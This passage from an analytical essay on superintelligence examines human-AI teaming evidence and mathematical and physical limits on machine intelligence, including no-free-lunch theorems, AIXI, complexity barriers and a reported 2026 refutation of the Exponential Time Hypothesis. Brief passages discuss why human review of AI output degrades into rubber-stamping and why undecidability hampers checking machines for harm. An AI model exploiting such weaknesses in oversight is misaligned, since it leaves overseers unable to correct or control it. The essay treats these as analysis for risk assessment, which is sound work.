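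The standard for plans is similar. Suppose a machine acts to maximise some quantity *U*, and someone predicts that it will follow plan π₀. If people can think of a plan π₁ for which E[*U* | π₁] is greater than E[*U* | π₀], they should doubt the prediction. The machine might not follow π₁ either, because there could be an even better plan that nobody has thought of. A story in which the machine loses through a blunder any reader can spot is therefore not about a superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sense.

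The standard only compares the machine with people, so a machine can meet it without being omnipotent. If a machine gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, its forecast is efficient because nobody can do better, even though the machine doesn't know how the coin will land. An efficient machine can fail at many things, as long as people couldn't have told it how to succeed.

Efficiency doesn't imply a large lead either, since the machine forecasts the coin efficiently but no better than people do. A machine could also be far ahead of people and still make some mistakes that they could catch. A bounded-domain superintelligence must have a large lead, and it would be harder to stop if it were also efficient.

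Yudkowsky's standard also works better when people use AI. People who have a copy of the machine can always match it, so it can't beat them. But it is still efficient relative to them if they can't improve on its answers, which we can test.

### Human–engine teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of such tests. *AI in Chess* (2026), an online overview, dates the era of the "centaur", a human and a computer playing as a team, from 1998 to about 2014. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded from a 2005 tournament that allowed such teams that a weak player with a machine and a good method was better than a strong computer alone, and even better than a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

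Correspondence chess is useful for following what happened next, because players have days to think about each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one earlier game he reached a position where a 2014 opening book recommended castling. The engines of the time rated the move highly because White was a pawn up, but it led to a drawn ending. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning ending that was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new idea on move 12, which he calls "human inspired and computer confirmed".

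By then, engines had been far stronger than any unaided human for years, but they were not efficient, because a person who worked hard enough could still find mistakes in their evaluations.

Newer engines based on neural networks left human players much less to find. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In one game of that final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn. He thought he could force the pawn one square further, but this would have taken more than the 50 moves allowed without a capture or a pawn move, so he tried something else and drew.

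A player posting in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd championship, which began in 2022. They also found 136 draws and only one decisive game in a 2024 qualifying event. The loser blundered with a move that wasn't among the engine's top five suggestions.

These results don't show that an engine alone would beat a person with an engine. Perfectly played chess is probably a draw, and once both sides play almost perfectly, there is little left for a partner to improve. In work with more room for improvement, people might keep contributing for longer. But chess players did lose their ability to improve on the engine, even when they could use it and had days for each move.

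### Experiments outside chess

In most other kinds of work, we have to rely on experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

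The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the team beat both by 0.46, and when the AI did, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the team 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

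Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers built an automated review that AI agents keep up to date. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the teams did worse by 0.35 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Removing outliers reduced the gap to 0.20. So a company can truthfully report that AI makes its staff better at a task even when the AI would do better alone.

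A person free to copy the machine's answer can always do as well as the machine, but these averages show that people often do worse because they overrule it at the wrong times. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that mastering a tool takes practice, and most participants got very little. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 trials and never told them whether they had been right. When people got both AI explanations and feedback on the outcome, teams tended to beat the better partner by 0.30, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences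 between the studies may explain the gap.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for teamwork. It analyses the answers that 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) got 71 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B (a small model from Meta) got 39 per cent. People's scores rose by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, enough to beat GPT-4o alone, and by about 16 with Llama. They weren't just copying, because they also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone.

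Conversation seems to have made the difference. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which people received one-way advice, the team did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. But GPT-4o, now an old model, left 29 per cent of the questions for a partner to help with, whereas a model that got 98 per cent right would have left 2 per cent.

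### When a partner helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a team can beat both of its members. They consider decisions with two options, and show that success depends on each side's ability to correct the other's errors. The comparison with the machine comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose the machine is right in a fraction *a* of cases. Its partner fixes a fraction *r* of its errors and spoils a fraction *s* of its correct answers. The team is then right in *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r* of cases, which is more than *a* only if

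(1 − *a*)*r* > *as*.

Suppose the partner fixes half of the machine's errors. If the machine is right 73 per cent of the time, as with the birds and the hotel reviews, the partner helps as long as they wrongly change less than about 18 per cent of its correct answers. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about one in 200. As the machine improves, its partner has to become much more careful to avoid making the results worse.

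People may also become worse at catching errors. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which the AI's large advantage over people discourages them from correcting it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists some likely reasons. People accept bad advice because the system seems authoritative, reject good advice because they don't understand it, and grow less vigilant after seeing many accurate answers.

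A human partner can still help a very good machine by having information that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg can overrule the formula, however accurate it usually is. Yudkowsky makes the same exception for private information in his comparison with the stock market. But the human loses this advantage once the machine is given the same information.

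Dividing the work may also be better than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 review, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the division may not have been the cause. People can contribute when they are better at some part of the work, or when only they can do it, such as examining a patient or signing a contract. If a machine were far better at every part of the thinking, people would be needed only for the rest of the work.

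Checking also takes time. A person who needs six minutes to review each hour of the universal worker's output can review only ten hours of it per hour, so the pair can work only ten times as fast as a human, not 50. More reviewers would help only if they could work on separate pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, either the person will approve decisions without really checking them or the system will lose out to a faster and less safe competitor. They prefer auditing and monitoring.

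## What do existing theorems say about the limits of intelligence?

Critics of superintelligence often cite several theorems in mathematics and computer science that apply to every possible machine. Such theorems can limit performance, meaning how well any system could do a task. In tic-tac-toe, for example, no player can beat a careful opponent. They can also limit construction, meaning whether people could find or train a system that does the task well with feasible data, computing power and time. A perfect chess player is possible in theory because chess is a finite game, but knowing this doesn't help anyone build one.

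### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods do equally well when we average their results over every possible problem. A problem here is a function *f* that gives each point in a finite set *X* a value from a finite set *Y*, so there are |*Y*|^|*X*| possible problems. A search method looks at one point after another, never looks at the same point twice, and can use the values it has already seen to decide where to look next. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂, and any number of looks *m*, the theorem states that

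Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where *d* is any particular sequence of *m* values and the sum runs over all the functions. So if every function is equally likely, both methods have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of values.

The smallest interesting case has two points, A and B, each with the value 0 or 1, which makes four possible functions. Two methods search for a 1, one starting with A and the other with B.

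| Value at A | Value at B | Looks needed, A first | Looks needed, B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method succeeds on its first look in two of the four cases and needs a second look in one, so neither is better on average. The same is true of much larger problems and much cleverer methods. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that always climbs uphill finds high ground no faster than one that always walks downhill.

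This result depends on giving every function equal weight, so it doesn't prove that nothing could be generally intelligent. If we learn that A always has the value 1, only the last two rows of the table remain. Looking at A first then succeeds immediately every time, while looking at B first does so only half the time. Igel and Toussaint (2004) state in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that all methods do equally well on average over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the values among the points always gives another function in the set. The last two rows fail this test, because swapping the values 1 and 0 gives a function that we have ruled out. Real problems usually fail it too. For example, shuffling the heights of all the points on a map of the Alps would produce a jumble of spikes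 unlike any real mountain range.

Wolpert also proved a version of the theorem for learning. Averaged over every possible way of labelling a set of cases "yes" or "no", any learner gets half of the unseen cases right. But *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that if every labelling is equally likely, as this average assumes, the training examples provide no evidence about the unseen cases, which is why no learner can do better than half.

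Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are far from random. They use Kolmogorov complexity, K(*x*), the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list itself. At most about two in a million random strings of binary digits have a program at least 20 digits shorter than the string, while real data sets compress by far more than 20 digits.

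Goldblum and colleagues also converted tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on web pages into images, and used the images to train networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict the right labels even though the tables had none of the spatial patterns of a photograph. Very different subjects evidently share enough structure for one kind of learner to exploit.

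The no-free-lunch theorem limits performance averaged over all imaginable worlds, and it leaves open how well a machine could do in ours. It applies to human brains as well as computers, yet humans can do science. It does rule out a machine that can solve any problem without information about its world, but a bounded-domain superintelligence doesn't need that ability.

François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests for AI, draws a more moderate conclusion from the theorem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thinks a system can be general only relative to some range of tasks, and that human intelligence is general over the range that matters to humans. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. If Chollet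 is right, anyone who calls a machine general should say over what range. For a bounded-domain superintelligence, that range is the work humans already do.

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly argued about the same issue. LeCun said that general intelligence doesn't exist, because humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

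LeCun responded by calculating that brains can sort signals from the optic nerve into two groups in only a vanishingly small share of the possible ways. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each one carries a 0 or a 1, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting them. He estimated that describing all the connections in a brain would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, so brains can carry out at most 2^(3 × 10¹⁵) of these sortings. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all the sortings that brains can't do are as patternless as coin tosses, and nobody has any use for them.

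LeCun and Hassabis could both be right, since LeCun was counting every possible function and Hassabis was describing a learner with unlimited resources. LeCun's argument doesn't imply a limit just above human level. If people are as specialised as he says, better specialists are probably possible, and he has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent.

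### Universal intelligence and its maximum

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate, used an average over problems to define intelligence in 2007. Instead of giving all problems the same weight, they gave more to the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the sum runs over all environments a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment whose shortest program has ten digits gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program has twenty digits gets about one in a million. The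 total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) discusses AIXI, an ideal agent that has the highest possible score. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can work out in general which programs will ever produce an output. AIXI's score is therefore a limit on performance that real machines can approach but never reach.

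We can't infer from the existence of a maximum how far below it people are. Hutter thinks we are probably a long way below, but he can't rule out that we are already "near-optimal goal achievers". His example of chess shows that there can be a lot of room above human performance even when the maximum is out of reach. Perfect play requires following every line to the end of the game, which might take all the matter in the universe to compute, yet ordinary computers beat every grandmaster without it. He adds that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny difference in score might decide which one survives, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. So the size of a lead on this scale may be a poor guide to how dangerous the lead is.

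Another weakness of the scale is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and no language is obviously the correct one. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this makes the scores entirely subjective, and that AIXI behaves very badly with an unlucky choice of language. For bounded-domain superintelligence, weighting environments by how much they resemble human work would make more sense. There would still be a maximum score, but nobody knows how far below it the best people would be.

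The theory also doesn't explain how to build an intelligent machine. Hutter has described a version of AIXI that a computer could run, but it has to check every program up to some length *l*, so the work grows as 2ˡ. Pinker raised this kind of exponential growth as an objection to the sped-up Einstein, and here the objection succeeds because the method has no shortcuts.

### Problems that nobody can solve, or not quickly

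Some problems have no general solution. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) says he thinks no machine, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved that no such machine can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

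Turing's result is a theorem about an abstract model, the Turing machine. To apply it to real machines, Fox relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system can. Nobody can prove the thesis mathematically, but physics supports it. Ordinary computers can simulate quantum systems, although the simulation may take exponentially longer.

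In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argues against runaway growth in machine intelligence using computational complexity, the theory of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. More speed doesn't make an undecidable problem decidable, and even exponential improvements in computers can't keep up with algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially. Walsh accepts that much of the theory concerns worst cases, and that AI programs often do well in practice by using rules of thumb. But he says there are limits to how good these rules can be, so even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems well. He still predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

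In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This seems right, since people can't solve the halting problem either and don't need to in order to design a virus or take over a company. Yampolskiy is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers, or some undiscovered machine more powerful than a Turing machine, would escape most of the limits in complexity theory. Fox gives good reasons to doubt that the undiscovered machine could exist, and most computer scientists don't expect quantum computers to solve the hardest problems efficiently.

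The best-known of these puzzles belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of problems a computer can also solve in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any of them would give us fast algorithms for everything in NP. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

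*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay published by the investment firm Pebblebed, bases a case against AI catastrophe on this belief. It argues that stories about superintelligence assume godlike powers of computation, but that hard problems would constrain any machine just as they constrain us. It adds that we could even create such constraints on purpose, as cryptographers do when they design codes that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem.

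This is a good argument against an unbounded superintelligence, but a much weaker one against a bounded superintelligence, because people face the same hard problems and the machine only has to do better than people. Pebblebed also underestimates how much is possible without a method that works quickly in every case. One of the essay's examples is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, but in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points and proved that none was shorter. Encryption is a better example of a problem that might defeat any machine, but hackers usually get around it by stealing passwords or exploiting faulty software.

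Undecidability can also make it harder for people to control a machine. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no program could decide, for every possible machine, whether it would harm people, because such a program could also solve the halting problem. Fox disputes how generally this reasoning applies and finds that checking a machine for a given trait isn't always logically impossible. Even where no check can work for every machine, engineers might be able to prove that a particular machine is safe if they designed it with the proof in mind.

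### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems removed one of the barriers that complexity theorists had relied on. That barrier concerned 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem in which the task is to find out whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition mentions three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The best algorithm known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems.

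Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) states it as the claim that there is some constant *c* greater than zero for which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps. Under the hypothesis, researchers could still hope to reduce *c*, but not to zero. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, in the form of an algorithm that runs faster than this bound allows.

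Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own refutation the next day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's algorithm also counts how many assignments satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem. Both companies published versions that a computer can check. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who contributed the main ideas but used ChatGPT extensively.

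If such a barrier fell, a new algorithm might take 2^√n steps where the old one took 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. With 2,500 variables, √n is 50, so the new algorithm would need about 10¹⁵ steps, which would take 13 days on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The number of steps in the old one has 753 digits, so it would never finish. With 10,000 variables, four times as many, √n is 100, and the new algorithm would need about 10³⁰ steps. That would take 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The fall of the barrier would make some impossible problems easy, but problems only a few times larger would remain out of reach.

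The real improvement is much smaller than in this invented case. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)) steps, leaving aside constants and smaller factors. With constants of one and base-2 logarithms, this beats 1.307ⁿ only above about 10¹⁶⁸ variables, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. With the real constants, the threshold is even higher. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm simply tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could ever store. Fortnow and Gasarch add that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling-salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

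The refutation matters mainly because it weakens the evidence for other barriers. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must take a long time to solve. Those problems may still be hard, but these arguments no longer show it. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) includes a note from two years earlier about why people believe in such limits. One reason it gives for thinking that P and NP differ is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed, which it considers worth noting but not mathematical evidence. Another is that a single fast algorithm would make everything in NP easy, which seems too good to be true.

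Narrower conjectures have less support. The note's example is 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers. Experts believed that no algorithm could do this in far fewer than *n*² steps, but they had little evidence except failed attempts and personal opinion. Failed attempts show that such an algorithm is hard for people to find, but a machine that is far better at research might still find one.

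AI has strengthened some barriers as well. OpenAI proved the unique games conjecture in the autumn of 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) describe in *Open No More*. It implies limits on approximate solutions, the kind Walsh had in mind. Suppose we want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known algorithm always gets within about 12 per cent of the best division. The theorem implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better result for every network, unless P equals NP. A superintelligence would face the same limit in the worst case, although it might do much better on the networks it encountered in practice.

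P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow and Gasarch see no sign that the new results bring anyone closer to settling it. They note that even OpenAI's system solved fewer than a tenth of the problems its developers gave it. But in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), they say they are running out of practical problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still require P to equal NP. If they are right, NP-hardness does limit performance but rules out little of the work people want done, so outside cryptography it would give us little protection from a machine that is good at that work.

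### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

The results so far are mostly about how well a machine could perform. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved a limit on what people can build. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that nobody can feasibly create a machine with human-like or human-level intelligence by training it on data. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys".

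The proof starts with an imaginary engineer working under very favourable conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a probability distribution *D*, each consisting of a situation and a suitable human response. She can use any learning method, but has to find a program of limited length that responds suitably to new situations noticeably more often than chance. The theorem states that no method can do this in polynomial time for every *D*, assuming that even randomized algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. This assumption is closely related to the belief that P and NP are different, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect it.

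Van Rooij and colleagues prove this by connecting the engineer's task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be NP-hard. In that problem, either a short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program fits it better than chance, and the task is to find out which. If the engineer had a fast method that worked for every distribution, she could run it on the data and find the answer by checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which the assumption rules out.

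The problem is the phrase "for every *D*". In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and responses. Hirahara's result shows that some distributions are very hard to learn from, but not that human behaviour is one of them. To repair the proof, Guerzhoy says, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and take account of the biases of particular learning systems, meaning the kinds of pattern each tends to find first.

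Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against treating the theorem as a limit on building real systems. The proof has the same gap as the no-free-lunch argument, because it covers many kinds of data that don't resemble human behaviour. If arbitrary distributions are allowed, the same reasoning would show that no machine can feasibly learn to recognise birds, yet machines have done so for years. Someone might still describe what is special about human behaviour and prove that learning it is intractable, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't done this.

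Even a repaired proof might not apply to bounded-domain superintelligence, because such a machine could do human work well without behaving like a human. In 2017, for example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess far better than any person by playing against itself, without studying any human games. The theorem also concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so it doesn't establish whether the situations people meet at work are already too complex. At least one physical process, evolution, has produced human-level intelligence, but it took so long that it is a poor guide to what engineers could do.

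### How fast physics lets a machine think

Physics also limits performance, and its limits make it easier to compare machines with people. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, though these are rough because nobody knows how much of what neurons do matters for thinking. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that quantum mechanics allows a one-kilogram computer to perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, at least 10³⁴ times as many as the brain. This is a theoretical upper limit, because to reach it the computer would have to turn all its mass into usable energy, which would make it resemble a nuclear explosion.

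Energy use gives a more realistic comparison. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at this limit. Even if each arithmetic operation erases a thousand bits, a computer at Landauer's limit could do about 700 to 7,000 times as many operations as the brain on the same power. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better. Computers can also use far more power than a brain does, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much as 50 million brains.

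Signals also travel much faster in machines. The quickest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres a second, and light is 2.5 million times faster. Walsh is sceptical about runaway progress, but he agrees that physics probably limits electronic machines much less strictly than biology and chemistry limit our brains. He adds that we have no particular reason to think human intelligence is either close to the limit or far below it. That is fair for intelligence as a whole, but we know that the limit on raw speed is far above us.

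How much the speed helps depends on the work. It helps little if a machine can only check possibilities one by one, as in Pinker's search through theories. A computer 10³⁵ times as fast as the brain could handle only about 116 more true-or-false variables in the same time. And if a forecast fails because of chaos, noise or missing measurements, faster thinking may not improve it at all. Speed helps far more in work like Einstein's, which has plenty of shortcuts. But a fast computer still needs a good program to run, and we can't learn from the physical limits how hard that program is to find.

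## If the limits on building intelligence are unknown, which side does that help?

In 1824, Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines that lets engineers calculate the most work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. No accepted theory specifies how good a machine could become at human work, or how much data, computing power and ingenuity it would take to get there. Critics of superintelligence therefore object that anyone who forecasts machines far better than us is relying on imagination rather than known constraints.

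In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport writes, "We have no idea how to create such machines," and adds that we don't even know whether they are possible. He also says that they are many key innovations away and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. His premise isn't enough to support these further claims, because someone who has no idea how to build a machine can't know how many inventions are still missing.

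### The nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner

Pinker was more careful in his 2022 exchange with Aaronson. He granted that it is foolish to declare what a technology will never do, pointing out that controlled fission and the moon landings did happen. But he thought it just as foolish to extrapolate from imagination "rather than the constraints, costs, and benefits". His example was a nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which would need heavy shielding and offer its owner little benefit beyond not having to plug it in.

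An invention can therefore be possible and still never be built, because it is too hard to make or because nobody wants it enough. Pinker suspects both apply to a machine that surpasses us at everything. He says the methods behind recent successes won't carry over to many other problems. A language model can learn from an enormous amount of text, but nobody can train a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. He also asks why anyone would pay to duplicate an entire human, including wishes such as becoming famous or proving a pet idea right.

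The doubt about benefits is the weaker of the two. A bounded-domain superintelligence needs human skills but not human ambitions, and employers already pay a great deal for those skills. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, says AI companies have built perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history. The vacuum cleaner also had a cheap rival in the wall socket, while curing cancer has no comparable alternative. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this obstacle "disinclination" in a list that Hutter summarises. Hutter considers it the obstacle most likely to prevent runaway growth in machine intelligence, though still not very likely to do so.

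The difficulty is more serious. Chalmers's list also includes diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more work than the one before, and local maxima, where every small change to a design makes it worse even though some very different design would be better. Either could stop engineers far below the limits set by physics, and Hutter agrees that engineering problems may end the process early. But we can dismiss the nuclear vacuum cleaner because we know roughly what it would cost and what it would be worth. Nobody knows what superintelligence would cost, so the example shows only that some possible inventions are never built.

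### What held the brain back

Aaronson replied that human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of what physics allows. Brains evolved under restrictions that a data centre doesn't have. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain has to be light enough to carry and run on the food its owner can find. Evolution also shaped it for survival and reproduction, which didn't depend on understanding subjects like algebraic number theory.

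Size is the less convincing part of this argument. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours, but elephants can't do number theory, so a bigger brain is clearly not enough. The point about evolution is better. If evolution never selected for a skill, it would be quite a coincidence if we were close to the best possible performance at it. Bostrom has made a related suggestion, that we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. Once our ancestors were just clever enough to farm and write, their societies changed much faster than their brains could evolve.

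The argument is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Nick Nolan, a commenter who sided with Pinker, wrote that we are optimised for picking berries, avoiding predators and living in small groups, and that we slow down when we do anything else. He meant this as evidence that intelligence is always specialised. It also implies that human ability leaves more room for improvement in mathematics, programming and engineering, which evolution never prepared us for, than in reading other people's intentions, which our ancestors had to do every day.

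Nothing in the brain's history shows us how to build something better. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects sceptical arguments, including one that evolution used an amount of computation that engineers would find hard to replicate. Aaronson's reply gives us reason to expect a high limit on performance, but the limit on what we can build could still be low.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper bound at all, and shows that the answer can depend on the scale. Suppose perfect play in chess scores 1 and every weaker program has a score *I* between 0 and 1. We could instead rate each program by 1/(1 − *I*). A program with a score of 0.9 then gets 10, and one with 0.99 gets 100. The rating grows without limit as play approaches perfection, even though the programs play exactly as before. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a gain of 0.001 is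 a tiny improvement wherever it occurs. He thinks the scale for the real world, which is far richer than chess, might be genuinely unbounded, but he doesn't claim to know. For a threat model, what a machine could do with its lead matters more than whether the scale has an upper bound.

### Where progress levels off

Alexander argues from the record of AI progress. In his October letter to Pinker, he accepted that progress will level off, but saw "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below human level. (The asymptote is the level that progress approaches as it flattens out.) He had made the case at greater length earlier in 2026, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten.

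A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, which climbs faster and faster before it flattens. The total number of cases in an epidemic follows one, because the disease eventually runs out of people to infect. The airspeed record also flattened. Jets replaced propellers, each technology improved until it reached its limit, and the record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody would pay for the next step. People who doubt that AI will become very powerful often point out that every exponential curve eventually becomes a sigmoid. Alexander agrees, but says that the curve needn't start to flatten just when someone is looking at the graph.

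Alexander gives three examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten out, but in many countries they kept falling. Official forecasters kept predicting that solar power installations would level off, but installations kept growing. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's graph of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and the next model released beat the team's forecast. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a predicted slowdown arrives.

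The best way to predict where the curve will bend is to understand what drives it, as an engineer might have calculated the top speed of a ramjet. AI forecasters understand some of what drives AI progress, such as the cost of data centres. But they don't know why scaling laws (the formulas that predict how a model improves with more data and computing power) work, or whether they will keep working.

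For people who trust none of the forecasters' models, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, which says that a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted already. The law assumes that we are equally likely to be looking at any point in the trend's lifetime. If the trend has lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts at least *s* more is then

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

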